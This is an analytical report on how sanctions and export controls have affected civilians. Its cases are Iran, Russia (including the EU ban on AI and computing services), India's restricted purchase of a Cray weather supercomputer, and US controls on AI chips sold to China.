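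In May 2024, OFAC wrote D-2, a licence meant to help civilians communicate with one another, into its permanent regulations and narrowed it at the same time. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Restricts Types of Computers Authorized Under Iran General License* (2024) reports that the revised list now limits the computing power of the laptops, tablets and personal computers that companies may send to Iran.

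As with medicines, companies may still refuse a legal sale, since blocking a whole country is cheaper than checking each customer. A user on a forum run by the games company EA complained, in a post titled *Hello, I'm from Iran*, that EA's app was barred in Iran, and quoted the announcement of D-2, which covers online games. This single complaint does not show why EA barred the app, but it suggests that not every provider returned after the licence was made clearer. It is much harder to tell how many cloud or code-hosting companies returned, or whether anyone's health or income suffered because others stayed away.

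Iran's government also cuts its own citizens off from the internet. According to Willkie (2022), another law firm, OFAC issued D-2 while the authorities were trying to shut down internet access for most of the population during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police. When a foreign company blocks Iran, only its own service stops working there, whereas a government shutdown cuts off foreign services regardless of what their owners or American rules allow. A clinic that loses its video consultations during a shutdown has therefore lost them because of the government rather than sanctions. Over time, the effects of both kinds of blocking can add up, since a user who cannot open a foreign service may switch to a domestic one that the government can monitor or turn off.

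### UN sanctions return, and then war

UN sanctions on Iran came back into force on 28 September 2025. *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war*, an Al Jazeera essay by health researchers, warned that the health system could suffer as it had before. This was a forecast based on evidence from before 2015, and a reasonable one given what happened in pharmacies in 2012. But the United States had restored its own sanctions in 2018, and many banks and suppliers had already left, so the return of the UN measures may have added less harm than the first wave did.

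War broke out on 28 February 2026, exactly five months after the UN sanctions returned, leaving little time to observe their effects. WHO's *Situation report No.1* (2026) lists 1,255 deaths, 15,103 injuries and 18 attacks on health care in Iran by 11 March, all resulting from the fighting. The war also disrupted the medical supply chain in ways that could easily be mistaken for effects of sanctions. According to Health Policy Watch's *War with Iran Paralyzes Dubai's Global Humanitarian Supply Hub*, closed airspace and restrictions on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz halted work at WHO's supply hub in Dubai and cut off access to about $18 million of health supplies for the region.

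If a pharmacy in Tehran ran out of inhalers in April 2026, the cause could have been a cautious bank, a closed shipping route or a surge in demand from the wounded. Good monthly data from the previous autumn and winter would help to separate these causes. But under the SHAMS timetable, countries were to spend those months appointing contacts and setting up committees. They were to start collecting data only in May 2026, after the war had changed the baseline.

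## Russia since 2022: chips, software and cloud services withheld from a large economy

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it could still buy most Western machines, software and drugs, whereas Iran had lived with American trade bans for decades. Russia therefore had more to lose from new restrictions than Iran did, but it also had more industry and money. Russia can veto UN sanctions as a permanent member of the Security Council, so the restrictions come from the United States, the European Union and their allies. Many other countries, including China and India, have not joined them.

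### Chips and electronics

In February 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export a long list of chips, computers, telecommunications equipment and other technology to Russia. The requirement extends to some goods made abroad with American technology. For example, a Malaysian factory that uses American design software to make a chip on the list needs an American licence to sell it to a Russian buyer, even if the chip contains no American parts. The United States waived the rule on foreign-made goods for countries with similar controls.

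The European Union restricted exports of dual-use goods and other advanced technology to Russia. It exempted medical products unless the buyer was a Russian defence or security agency, according to *Medical Sanctions Against Russia*, an article on the ethics of these measures with evidence up to late 2023. For civilian users, the parallel rules for Belarus in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/355* (2022) exempt goods for humanitarian, medical and emergency purposes, as well as software updates and consumer communication devices. The exemptions for Russia also cover humanitarian and technical needs, though Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Russia Sanctions* describes them as narrow.

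American officials reviewed medical products case by case. By May 2023 the restricted list had grown to include imaging equipment, cameras and surgical supplies. Under guidance from July 2023, exporters had to certify that the goods would provide "direct patient care to civilian patients in a civilian treatment facility". A military hospital cannot meet this condition, and a regional hospital that also admits wounded soldiers might struggle to meet it.

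The EU has kept adding to the goods it restricts. Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia* reports that the additions in April 2026 included laboratory, hygienic and pharmaceutical glassware. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) presents the additions as a measure against Russia's military effort. But Russian drug makers had already run short of vials in 2022, so the effect on patients will depend on how easily suppliers can use the medical exemption.

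### Business and design software

A company that already owns software still needs someone to fix faults, install updates and, increasingly, run it in a data centre. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024) barred Americans from doing much of this work for anyone in Russia from 12 September 2024. The ban covers IT consultancy and design, which Orrick's *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls Intensify Pressure on Russia* describes as technical expertise for solving a client's problems with software, hardware or whole systems. It also covers support and cloud services for software used to manage a business or to design and manufacture products.

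Four days later the United States also restricted exports of similar software, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024). These programs are ordinary enough that exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

OFAC's *FAQ 1184* gives the ban's aim as disrupting the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT. The ban covers a narrow range of services but applies to every person and organisation in Russia. A clinic in Kazan that uses an American program to track its drug stocks could lose support for it, unless an American company owned the clinic or the Commerce Department allowed the program's export. The supplier therefore has to check Commerce's rules to find out what the Treasury's rules permit, and may not think this worthwhile for a single clinic.

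The ban does not cover all cloud computing. According to a statement in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Over 300 New Russia Sanctions Issued*, the measures are not meant to disrupt civil society or civilian telecommunications, and OFAC was keeping its existing permissions for certain telecommunications and internet services.

### AI and computing services

The EU went further in its 19th sanctions package of October 2025. From 25 November, it banned European companies from giving the Russian government or Russian organisations access to AI models, or to platforms for training and running them. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) notes that the ban also covers high-performance computing, including access to graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) says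 the aim is to block Russian access to "advanced digital capabilities".

The Commission explained the ban in guidance of 22 January 2026. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update*, the ban covers language models, image generators and specialised models, whether customers use them through a cloud platform or an interface built into other software. The summary gives no minimum amount of computing, so the ban seems to cover even renting one graphics processor for an afternoon.

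The EU's AI ban probably does not cover individuals. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describe the service restrictions as applying to the Russian government and to companies and other bodies. In a December 2022 answer, the Commission said that the earlier bans in the same article did not cover services to individuals. That answer predates the AI ban, but it suggests that a student in Moscow can still use a European chatbot even though her university cannot.

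A Russian hospital would have trouble getting AI services from European companies. Skadden (2025) lists only one ground on which authorities may permit AI or high-performance computing services: Russian nationals must strictly need them to work on international open-source projects. That would not cover a model that reads X-rays. The EU's earlier service bans allowed humanitarian exceptions, but it is unclear whether a hospital could use one to get AI services. The sanctions package that restricts these services also requires prior authorisation for any service to the Russian government that the EU has not already banned. If authorities treat a state hospital as part of the government, a European company may need permission even to service its booking system.

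From 25 May 2026 the EU also banned cybersecurity services for Russian organisations. A hospital that paid a European company to watch its network for intruders would notice the loss only when someone attacked it.

The AI ban has probably harmed few patients so far. A Russian hospital can use a Russian or Chinese provider, or download an open model and run it on chips already in the country. But the chip controls make those chips scarcer and more expensive, so the two restrictions together could do more harm than either alone. Providers can also cut off service abruptly, as Microsoft did in 2025 to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft.

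### Medicines and medical equipment

Most of the evidence on patients comes from 2022 and 2023, before the software and AI bans. It consists largely of market reports, official statements and journalism, with no comparison group. In August 2023, Physicians for Human Rights, an organisation that documents attacks on health care, had no data on how Western sanctions had affected Russians' health.

DSM Group, a Russian pharmaceutical market research company, found that sanctions had no direct effect on the availability of drugs in 2022. It found indirect effects, including shipping and payment problems, and shortages of cartons, vials and caps. The health minister denied any risk of shortages in November 2022 and again in March 2023.

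By November 2023, however, his ministry acknowledged shortages of antibiotics, insulin and cancer treatments. Some operations that needed imported supplies were delayed, and some patients had to change drugs abruptly. The ministry had an incentive to make Russia look unharmed, so its admission is more credible than its earlier denials. But the admission does not show how many patients went without treatment or for how long.

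The delay is consistent with warehouses running down their stocks during the first year. However, the war also increased demand for the same products. The army was short of antibiotics, tourniquets and other trauma supplies, and some families bought medicines for soldiers from pharmacies that were already short of stock. If a civilian could not find an antibiotic in 2023, the reason might have been that a foreign supplier could not get paid, that the army had bought more, or both.

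Russia's drug industry offered less protection than its size suggests. Russian factories made more than half of the medicines sold in the country, but 80% depended on imported raw materials. If 55% of medicines were made in Russia and that 80% applies to them, only 11% of all medicines sold were made there without imported raw materials. Chinese companies could not supply every missing ingredient, and Russian manufacturers were slow to get drugs with new ingredients recertified.

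Equipment was a harder problem, because Russia had imported 75% of its medical equipment in 2021. Suppose an optical part fails in a hospital's scanner. The part may be dual-use, in which case the exporter needs permission and has to certify who will use it. The hospital cannot send the scanner to the manufacturer, because Russian policy forbids moving medical equipment out of the country. It may find the part through a company in a third country, but at a high price and after a long wait.

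A lack of consumables can also stop a machine from working. Some laboratory analysers have electronic locks that reject any reagent not made by the original manufacturer, even if a Chinese substitute is chemically suitable. The manufacturer's locks would otherwise be only an expensive inconvenience, but if sanctions cut off the original reagents, the analyser cannot be used.

*Medical Sanctions Against Russia* finds no evidence that Russia faces a humanitarian disaster comparable to mass starvation. That is probably right, but mass starvation is a very high threshold for harm. As in Iran, national death rates would not show a few hundred extra deaths from a shortage of one drug, such as the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, which did run short.

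### Clinical trials and company withdrawal

The largest measured change was in clinical trials with foreign sponsors. The article reports 102 in March–August 2022 and 32 in September 2022–February 2023, a fall of 69%. It also reports seven by March 2023. If that figure covers March alone, it is slightly above the previous six months' monthly average and may not show a further fall. The series starts after the invasion, so it has no pre-war baseline.

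The law did not require most of this withdrawal. Exemptions for medicines remained, but large drug companies were reluctant to invest in Russia and had trouble with supplies, payments and recruiting patients. The sanctions caused some of the payment problems, while the war could have made recruitment harder even without them. The loss of trials was therefore neither wholly the result of export restrictions nor wholly a free choice by the companies.

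Some trial participants receive a new drug that helps them, while others receive the standard treatment, a placebo or a drug that fails. Seventy fewer trials therefore mean fewer chances of early access to new drugs and less income for Russian hospitals, but nobody can calculate from that number how many deaths resulted, if any.

### Household incomes and aircraft

Russian households' inflation-adjusted income fell by 1% in 2022 and began to grow again in early 2023. This average can hide large losses, such as those of a pensioner who depends on an imported drug. It also includes the effects of war spending, which raises some families' incomes through military pay and arms orders, so the small fall is not a good estimate of what the sanctions alone did.

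A ban on aircraft parts could make flying more dangerous before anyone can measure the harm. Western governments banned exports of aircraft and their parts to Russia in 2022, whereas the UN's ban on machinery exports to North Korea exempts parts that keep civilian airliners safe. Airlines can take parts from grounded planes, buy them through intermediaries or postpone maintenance, but postponing maintenance increases the risk to passengers. A rise in accidents would be hard to distinguish from chance at first. If a country normally has four serious accidents a year and missing parts raise the risk by 25%, it would have one more accident a year on average, while chance alone typically moves the count by about two.

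### What softened the effects

Russia could pay higher prices for what it needed. Heavy government borrowing sustained both consumer-goods production and spending on welfare, health and education. Russia also kept selling oil, partly through a "shadow fleet" of tankers operating outside Western restrictions. The EU had listed 557 of these ships by October 2025 and 673 by July 2026. The lists show that the trade was large and that the EU was still trying to stop it, but not how much Russia earned from it.

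Higher oil prices may have helped Russia. In July 2026 the EU suspended automatic changes to its price cap on Russian oil because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted the market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions*. Exporters that don't ship through the strait can profit when their competitors' oil can't get out.

Companies in third countries supplied some of what Western firms would not. In October 2025 the EU tightened export restrictions on 45 organisations that it accused of supporting Russia's military industry. Seventeen were outside Russia, with twelve in China (including Hong Kong), three in India and two in Thailand. The EU added 60 Russian and foreign organisations in April 2026. 24.hu's *Elfogadta az EU az Oroszország elleni 21. szankciós csomagot* (2026) reports that the EU added 51 more in July, some of them Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Turkish and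 Emirati. These lists show that Russian buyers had many intermediaries available. However, they concern military supplies and do not measure how many medical parts came by similar routes.

The EU has also started to ban some exports to countries through which goods reach Russia. In April 2026 it banned exports of certain metalworking machines and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan because it saw a persistent risk that they would end up in Russia. The ban may slow Russian military production, but it also denies the machines to Kyrgyz workshops that have nothing to do with the war.

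Payments are a weaker part of this system of substitutes. In July 2026 the EU froze the assets of 94 banks and major financial institutions and banned transactions with 33 more Russian lenders. This leaves importers of exempt medicine with fewer banks to use, and the remaining banks may refuse their payments out of caution, as many did with Iran. Foreign banks also respond to pressure. In April the EU removed five Chinese and Tajik banks from its list after they promised to stop dealings that undermined its sanctions.

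Russia could use some foreign technology without its owner's consent. Steptoe reports that the EU now bans transactions with organisations that have used European intellectual property without consent under Russian laws or court orders, and requires European owners to report such use. These rules suggest the practice was common enough to worry the EU, but they don't show how many hospitals or companies run unlicensed software.

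Unlicensed copying also works much better for installed software than for rented computing power. A hospital can run a copied accounting program on its own server for years, though without official updates. But a customer who loses access to rented graphics processors can't copy them, and has to find another provider or buy the chips.

### Would a poorer country have the same protection?

A poorer country would probably have fewer ways than Russia to cope with such restrictions. Many governments cannot borrow heavily in a crisis or use oil revenue to buy replacements for lost supplies. Their hospitals would compete with food and fuel importers for scarce foreign currency, as Cuba's did. A country without a drug industry would also have no factories that could switch to Chinese ingredients.

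The size of a country's market matters apart from its wealth, because setting up an indirect supply route has fixed costs. Suppose a trader spends $50,000 on finding a supplier, arranging payment and checking customs rules for scanner parts. This adds $100 per scanner if the trader serves 500 scanners, but $5,000 per scanner in a country with only ten, where the trader may not bother. A large manufacturer likewise has more reason to obtain a licence for Russia than for a market where it sells two machines a year.

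But a poor country may lose less from a narrow technology restriction. If few of its hospitals have scanners, fewer patients depend on foreign parts. Aid may also offset some of the harm, as it seems to have done in Sudan. The country most at risk may be one that has recently built a modern health system on imported equipment and cannot afford to replace its suppliers.

### Should drug companies have left?

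The bioethicist Art Caplan argued in Medscape in 2022 that drug companies should make ordinary Russians feel the consequences of the war. He wanted Russians to lose products that maintain their well-being as well as "cheeseburgers and boutique coffee". His argument holds only if civilians share responsibility for a government they tolerate and their anger could move President Vladimir Putin to change course.

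The second claim is doubtful. An autocratic government can arrest protesters or blame foreigners for empty pharmacies, so unhappy patients have no clear way to change its policy. Biersteker and colleagues, in 2013 research cited by the bioethics article, found that only 10% of targeted sanctions meant to force a change in behaviour were clearly effective, compared with 28% of those meant to deny a government money or materials. A company that withholds insulin from civilians is trying to force a change in behaviour, using very sick people as the means of pressure.

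Even if many Russians do share responsibility for the war, a drug shortage cannot be limited to them. It also affects children with leukaemia and people who oppose the war. Bayer, a German drug company, replied that withholding essential products would only multiply the war's toll on human life. Bayer earns money from those products, but that does not weaken its argument. Germani and colleagues likewise urged governments, in BMJ Global Health the same year, to avoid sanctions that violate the right to health.

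A stronger argument for leaving would be about money rather than public anger, since a company that sells in Russia pays taxes there. Suppose it sells $100 million of insulin and pays $5 million in tax. If it leaves, the government loses the $5 million but spends more on finding another supplier, and patients could go without insulin if it doesn't find one. The company could instead give up its profits, stop advertising and withdraw its less important products without putting anyone's insulin at risk. The tax argument is therefore much stronger for cosmetics than for essential drugs.

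*Medical Sanctions Against Russia* accepts that an army may in principle deny medical supplies to enemy soldiers who are still fighting. It still rejects medical sanctions as unworkable, because civilians, prisoners and severely wounded soldiers have a right to care and need the same antibiotics and bandages. This is a good reason not to ban the products themselves, but a weaker reason not to check who receives a shipment, since a supplier can sometimes deliver to a children's hospital without supplying the army.

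Several large drug companies stopped making new investments but continued to supply medicines, and promised to finish existing trials and provide participants with drugs afterwards. This protected current patients much better than leaving would have, but it still hurt the prospects of future patients. Russian researchers feared losing access to about 300 drugs planned for the following decade.

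## India's weather supercomputer: a narrow control on computing power

The European Union's ban on AI services for Russian organisations seems to apply to any amount of computing. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States and its allies moved towards restricting only computers above a set speed. That limit affected India when it tried to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon.

### Thresholds for fast computers

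In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on a list of restricted goods, and CoCom could block a member's sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department issued the export licences. Until the mid-1980s the rules covered nearly every computer sold to a communist country. By then, manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, which no government could realistically track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on models such as the IBM PC-XT.

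India was outside the Soviet bloc, so it fell under a separate agreement. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made the fastest computers, agreed to jointly control sales of them, including sales to non-communist countries. The agreement covered a list of about ten machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the American government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The two governments added new models that exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million calculations per second with decimal numbers. Buyers had to accept safeguards, which could include 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what the machine ran, and limits on who could use it.

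The United States also considered controlling the use of computers that never left the country. A declassified CIA document shows that most agencies supported a "no access" rule to keep citizens of countries under CoCom restrictions off the US government's own supercomputers.

The table follows Goodman and colleagues up to 1994 and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) after that. Mtops, the unit used from 1991, is roughly equivalent to Mflops but also counts other kinds of calculation.

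| From | Threshold | Sales it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 Mflops | Supercomputers sold outside the United States and Japan |
| 1991 | 195 Mtops | The same, with safeguards that varied by country |
| 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same |
| 1996 | 7,000 Mtops | Civilian buyers in India, China, Russia and similar countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | All buyers in those countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | All buyers in those countries |

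The threshold kept rising because ordinary computers kept getting faster. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so many would have needed a licence for export to India under the 1996 limit. Goodman and colleagues argue that a threshold should be higher than the speed of machines that governments cannot stop from spreading, but lower than the speed that important military work requires. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and expected it to pass 16,000 by 2000. They found groups of military uses starting at about 7,000 and 10,000 Mtops, so the range of sensible thresholds was narrow and shrinking. The government tended to postpone reviews until manufacturers complained loudly enough. American rules for AI chips now use a similar measure, total processing performance.

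Weather forecasting was itself one of the military uses of computers at around 10,000 Mtops. An accurate forecast can help commanders as well as farmers, so a reviewer can't be sure that a computer is harmless just because it runs only weather programs.

### From the X-MP/24 to the X-MP/14

From 1973, India's meteorological department used an IBM 360/44 that supported forecasts one or two days ahead, according to AIDMI, an Indian disaster-mitigation institute. By 1986, India wanted at least two supercomputers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on slower computers. After 150 hours, more than six of the ten days would have passed.

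By December 1986 the negotiations had been deadlocked for a year. American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, would use it to design nuclear weapons. The United States had wanted Americans to operate the computer or make surprise inspections. India rejected these demands as an infringement of its sovereignty, and the United States then reportedly dropped them.

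India asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but the United States would release only the single-processor X-MP/14. The two governments signed agreements for the $20 million sale in October 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports. India was then in a drought that affected over 300 million people, according to ThePrint's *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure*.

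India's government gave two different accounts of whether the smaller machine was good enough. In a letter to President Reagan that month, now in the National Security Archive (1987), Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi hoped that it would be "upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements". The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records that in November a minister told the upper house of parliament that the X-MP/14 "meets India's needs" and had the same processors as the larger model. The letter is probably the better guide, because the minister was defending the purchase against a question about its "inferior quality". But Gandhi had a reason to understate the machine's capability, since he was pressing for more American technology.

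The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) dedicated the Cray on 25 March 1989. Goodman and colleagues date its installation to 1986, which cannot be right because the two governments had not yet agreed on the sale. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had moved to the X-MP series in 1985, according to the research file *ECMWF*.

*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the Cray stayed under direct American security until 1994. According to a 1993 newspaper article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), aeronautical engineers tried to use the weather computer for urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles, and were turned away. Cray, which wanted to sell more machines, cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. But the story came from Indian newspapers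 that were complaining about American highhandedness, which makes it more credible.

Goodman and colleagues say the safeguards also made the supercomputer inaccessible to India's scientific community. In 1986 India had also planned to use a supercomputer to collect agricultural and health information, so the safeguards may have prevented some useful work unrelated to weapons.

### PARAM and the machine that Cray never delivered

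Around 1990 Cray built a second computer, worth $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years over how to stop India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. The worry had some basis, as the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America* reports that the British government listed the institute among organisations that obtained goods for India's missile programmes. The Wisconsin Project itself campaigned against such sales.

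India had meanwhile spent $10 million on developing its own supercomputer, PARAM. Its engineers joined many small, cheap processors that each worked on part of a problem. The PARAM 8600 of 1992 had a peak speed of 1,500 Mflops with 64 processors. According to Auerbach, a PARAM cost $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray, and the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the machine meant for Bangalore. By 1995 India had installed more than 30 PARAMs at home and abroad. It could use them in its nuclear programme without US permission, so the control had also become less effective as a security measure.

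PARAM was a less useful substitute for forecasters than its peak speed suggests. When a weather model runs on many processors, each one handles part of the map and must keep exchanging results with its neighbours. *Performance profiling and optimization of the NCMRWF's unified model (NCUM) vn13.0* (Gangwar, Routray and colleagues, 2026) measured the time this takes on one of the centre's recent computers. With 36 nodes (separate computers linked together), the model spent 62% of its time on the forecast calculations. With 288 nodes, it spent only 28% on them and most of the rest on communication.

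Programmers also had to adapt existing software to PARAM, and its developers employed over a hundred people to write programs for it. The weather centre did not install a PARAM until 1999, ten years after the Cray. PARAM's engineers could buy its processors on the open market, even though the United States restricted exports of finished supercomputers. A control on the processors would have made this substitute much harder to build.

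### What more computing power buys

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how wind, temperature and moisture change in each box over a short time step. Halving the width of the boxes requires four times as many boxes and time steps about half as long, so the computer has to do roughly eight times as much work. Forecasters can use a faster computer to make the boxes smaller, finish the forecast sooner, or run it several times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain it is.

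According to a later NCMRWF report, the centre ran a global model on the Cray from 1994, with 18 layers and a resolution equivalent to boxes about 160 km wide. If a second processor had doubled the machine's speed, the centre could have narrowed the boxes to about 127 km, run the same model twice, or produced each forecast in half the time. These would have been real improvements, but not a different kind of forecast. For comparison, Gangwar and colleagues describe a current system with boxes about 12 km wide, 70 layers and 22 versions of each forecast.

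The centre may have received its second processor later. Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* calls the centre's machine an X-MP/216, a name that implies two processors and more memory. The centre's history does not mention such an upgrade.

Computing power was only one of the limits on India's forecasts. The centre says its near-real-time global forecasts began in 1994, five years after the Cray arrived, though it may have done trial runs earlier. That gap suggests software, data and trained staff held it back as well. Much more recently, IndBiz's *India's meteorological agencies are using advanced tools to make accurate weather predications* still described a shortage of scientists and gaps in weather data from the Himalayas. Tropical weather is hard to forecast in any case, because it can turn from dry to very wet within hours, as Firstpost explains.

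### What farmers and coastal towns may have lost

Suppose a farmer has enough seed to sow once. She sows when rain falls in mid-June, but ten dry days follow and the seedlings die. A reliable week-long forecast might have persuaded her to wait, but a two-day forecast would not have warned her. The centre tried to reach farmers like her through a network of field units that issued farming advice based on its forecasts.

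The Verge Today's *India supercomputer monsoon forecast* cites a Reuters report that more accurate monsoon forecasts could raise Indian farm production by up to 15%. That estimate accompanied a plan for a far more powerful computer. NCAER, an Indian economic research institute, has studied the benefits of India's recent spending on monsoon forecasting and supercomputers. Its results would be a poor guide to the value of a second processor in 1989, because the centre's 2018 machine was about 100,000 times as fast as the one it acquired in 2001, which had replaced older equipment.

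A faster Cray would probably not have predicted the drought of 1987 either, because a ten-day forecast can warn of a dry week but not of a failed monsoon. In 2016, India still based its seasonal outlook on a statistical method that dated from British rule and used past weather patterns.

The available evidence does not justify blaming the control for later cyclone deaths. A second processor would not have let the model show the core of a cyclone, because boxes 127 km wide are still too coarse. It might have improved forecasts of a storm's path, since India's 48-hour regional forecasts took some of their data from the centre's global model. But to attribute deaths to the smaller machine, a researcher would have to show that a better forecast would have changed the warnings and that people would have received them and moved in time. Newspaper reports from the period and the centre's own history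 give no estimate of lives or harvests lost because of the delay or the smaller machine.

The evidence suggests that the control did modest rather than serious harm to India's weather forecasting. The negotiations lasted about two years, so the control could have delayed the agreement by roughly that long at most. The delay may have been shorter, because India needed time to choose a machine and did not establish the forecasting centre until 1988. India then got a computer that made medium-range forecasts possible, though Gandhi's letter suggests it fell short of what the government wanted. Scientists outside the weather centre may have lost more, since they could not use the Cray and had to wait for PARAM.

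The centre's reliance on old equipment in the later 1990s is harder to blame on the control. Martin and Raghuram report that by October 1996 the United States had relaxed its restrictions and Cray was offering newer models in India. However, according to an answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the supply of a later American supercomputer for weather forecasting was delayed. The answer does not give the cause.

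### Weather computers for China and civilian computers for the Soviet Union

In 1992 Cray wanted to sell China's weather service a $2 million computer that could do 958 million calculations per second. The fastest computer the United States and its allies had previously sold to China could do 70 million, according to a senator who opposed the deal. The Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (1992) reports that the State and Commerce departments supported the sale. The Pentagon objected that China could use the machine for research on nuclear weapons, missiles and anti-submarine warfare.

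Supporters argued that better forecasts would save lives in severe weather, though one official explained the State Department's position with the phrase "It's the economy, stupid". In February 1994, 14 months later, the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer was raised above the speed of this machine. If a control lasts only until ordinary technology catches up, a long licensing dispute can use up much of the time when the computer would be most valuable to civilians.

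Later sales to China's weather service show how supervision could work over many years. The Next Platform interviewed Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who tuned the service's computers and also monitored their use as a condition of the export licence. Every three months he reviewed the record of every program run, sorted the programs by user and purpose, and sent IBM a report for the American government. He never saw anything suspicious. IBM had a commercial interest in a clean report, but Christidis worked on the machines himself and would have been harder to fool than an occasional visitor.

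The Soviet Union also received some American computers for civilian work. In the 1970s the Ford administration let the manufacturer Control Data sell several large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and approved others for air traffic control. The Carter and Reagan administrations later cancelled several sales of high-end computers in response to Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan. A civilian buyer could therefore lose a computer because of its government's conduct, even if nobody suspected the buyer of planning misuse.

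## China since 2022: chip controls and the search for civilian harm

China's weather service could once buy fast American computers as long as an IBM employee checked what it ran on them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted a narrow range of products, the fastest AI chips, for every buyer in China, including both weapons laboratories and children's hospitals.

### From listed firms to a whole country

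At first the United States restricted sales to named companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei, which makes phones and telecommunications equipment, and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell them American technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration added controls on exports of advanced chips to all of China. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, describe the results as mixed. Chinese companies hid who would use the chips and for what, or bought them through unlisted firms and third countries.

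Nvidia, the American company that designs most high-end AI chips, responded to the 2022 limits with chips that fell just below them. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, the United States tightened the rules a year later to cover such chips and restricted sales to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China. In December 2024, the United States widened its restrictions on chip technology and chipmaking equipment.

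Licensing has since changed direction several times. The second Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a slower chip Nvidia made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's newest chips. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20.

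A Chinese company that wants H200s needs permission from two governments. Under a January 2026 rule, the seller must apply to the Commerce Department, certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and identify the final users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely. Total shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The chips travel from Taiwan to an American laboratory for testing, and the United States collects a 25% tariff on them. China's government then decides whether to let them in.

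Most of the chips were held up at either US licensing or Chinese import approval. Companies sought permission to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and Commerce approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Commerce granted these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and that no H200s had arrived by May. In November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

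Beijing's import limits make it harder to establish what would have happened without the American controls. If a Chinese cloud company was short of H200s in late 2026, its own government may have been the immediate cause. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing let some companies import foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, in a ratio described as 70:30. But Beijing wants to rely less on American chips partly because the United States has repeatedly restricted them, so the American controls may still have indirectly caused part of any such shortage.

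### What the controls leave alone

The country-wide limits depend on how powerful a chip is. They leave out the ordinary processors in phones, laptops and hospital computers, along with nearly all other consumer electronics and most medical equipment. Unlike the UN ban on machinery for North Korea, they do not affect a clinic that wants to import a water pump.

Listed companies face wider restrictions, and their customers can notice the effects. The controls on Huawei extended to technology for 5G phones, but Huawei still released one, the Mate 60 Pro, in 2023. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the release as a sign of how companies adapt.

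The limits apply to each chip, so a university that wants eight H200s needs a licence just as a company that wants 80,000 does. Tang and Tran report that defenders of high thresholds commonly argue that ordinary research needs orders of magnitude less computing than training the most advanced models. This is a good argument for limiting the *total* computing power a customer may use, but it does not help a small laboratory when the limits apply to individual chips.

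### Civilian uses one by one

The controls probably had little direct effect on hospital imaging in China. CT and MRI scanners generally produce images with processors well below the controls' performance limits, and scanners already in Chinese hospitals keep working whether or not China can buy H200s. Russian hospitals, by contrast, had trouble getting scanner parts.

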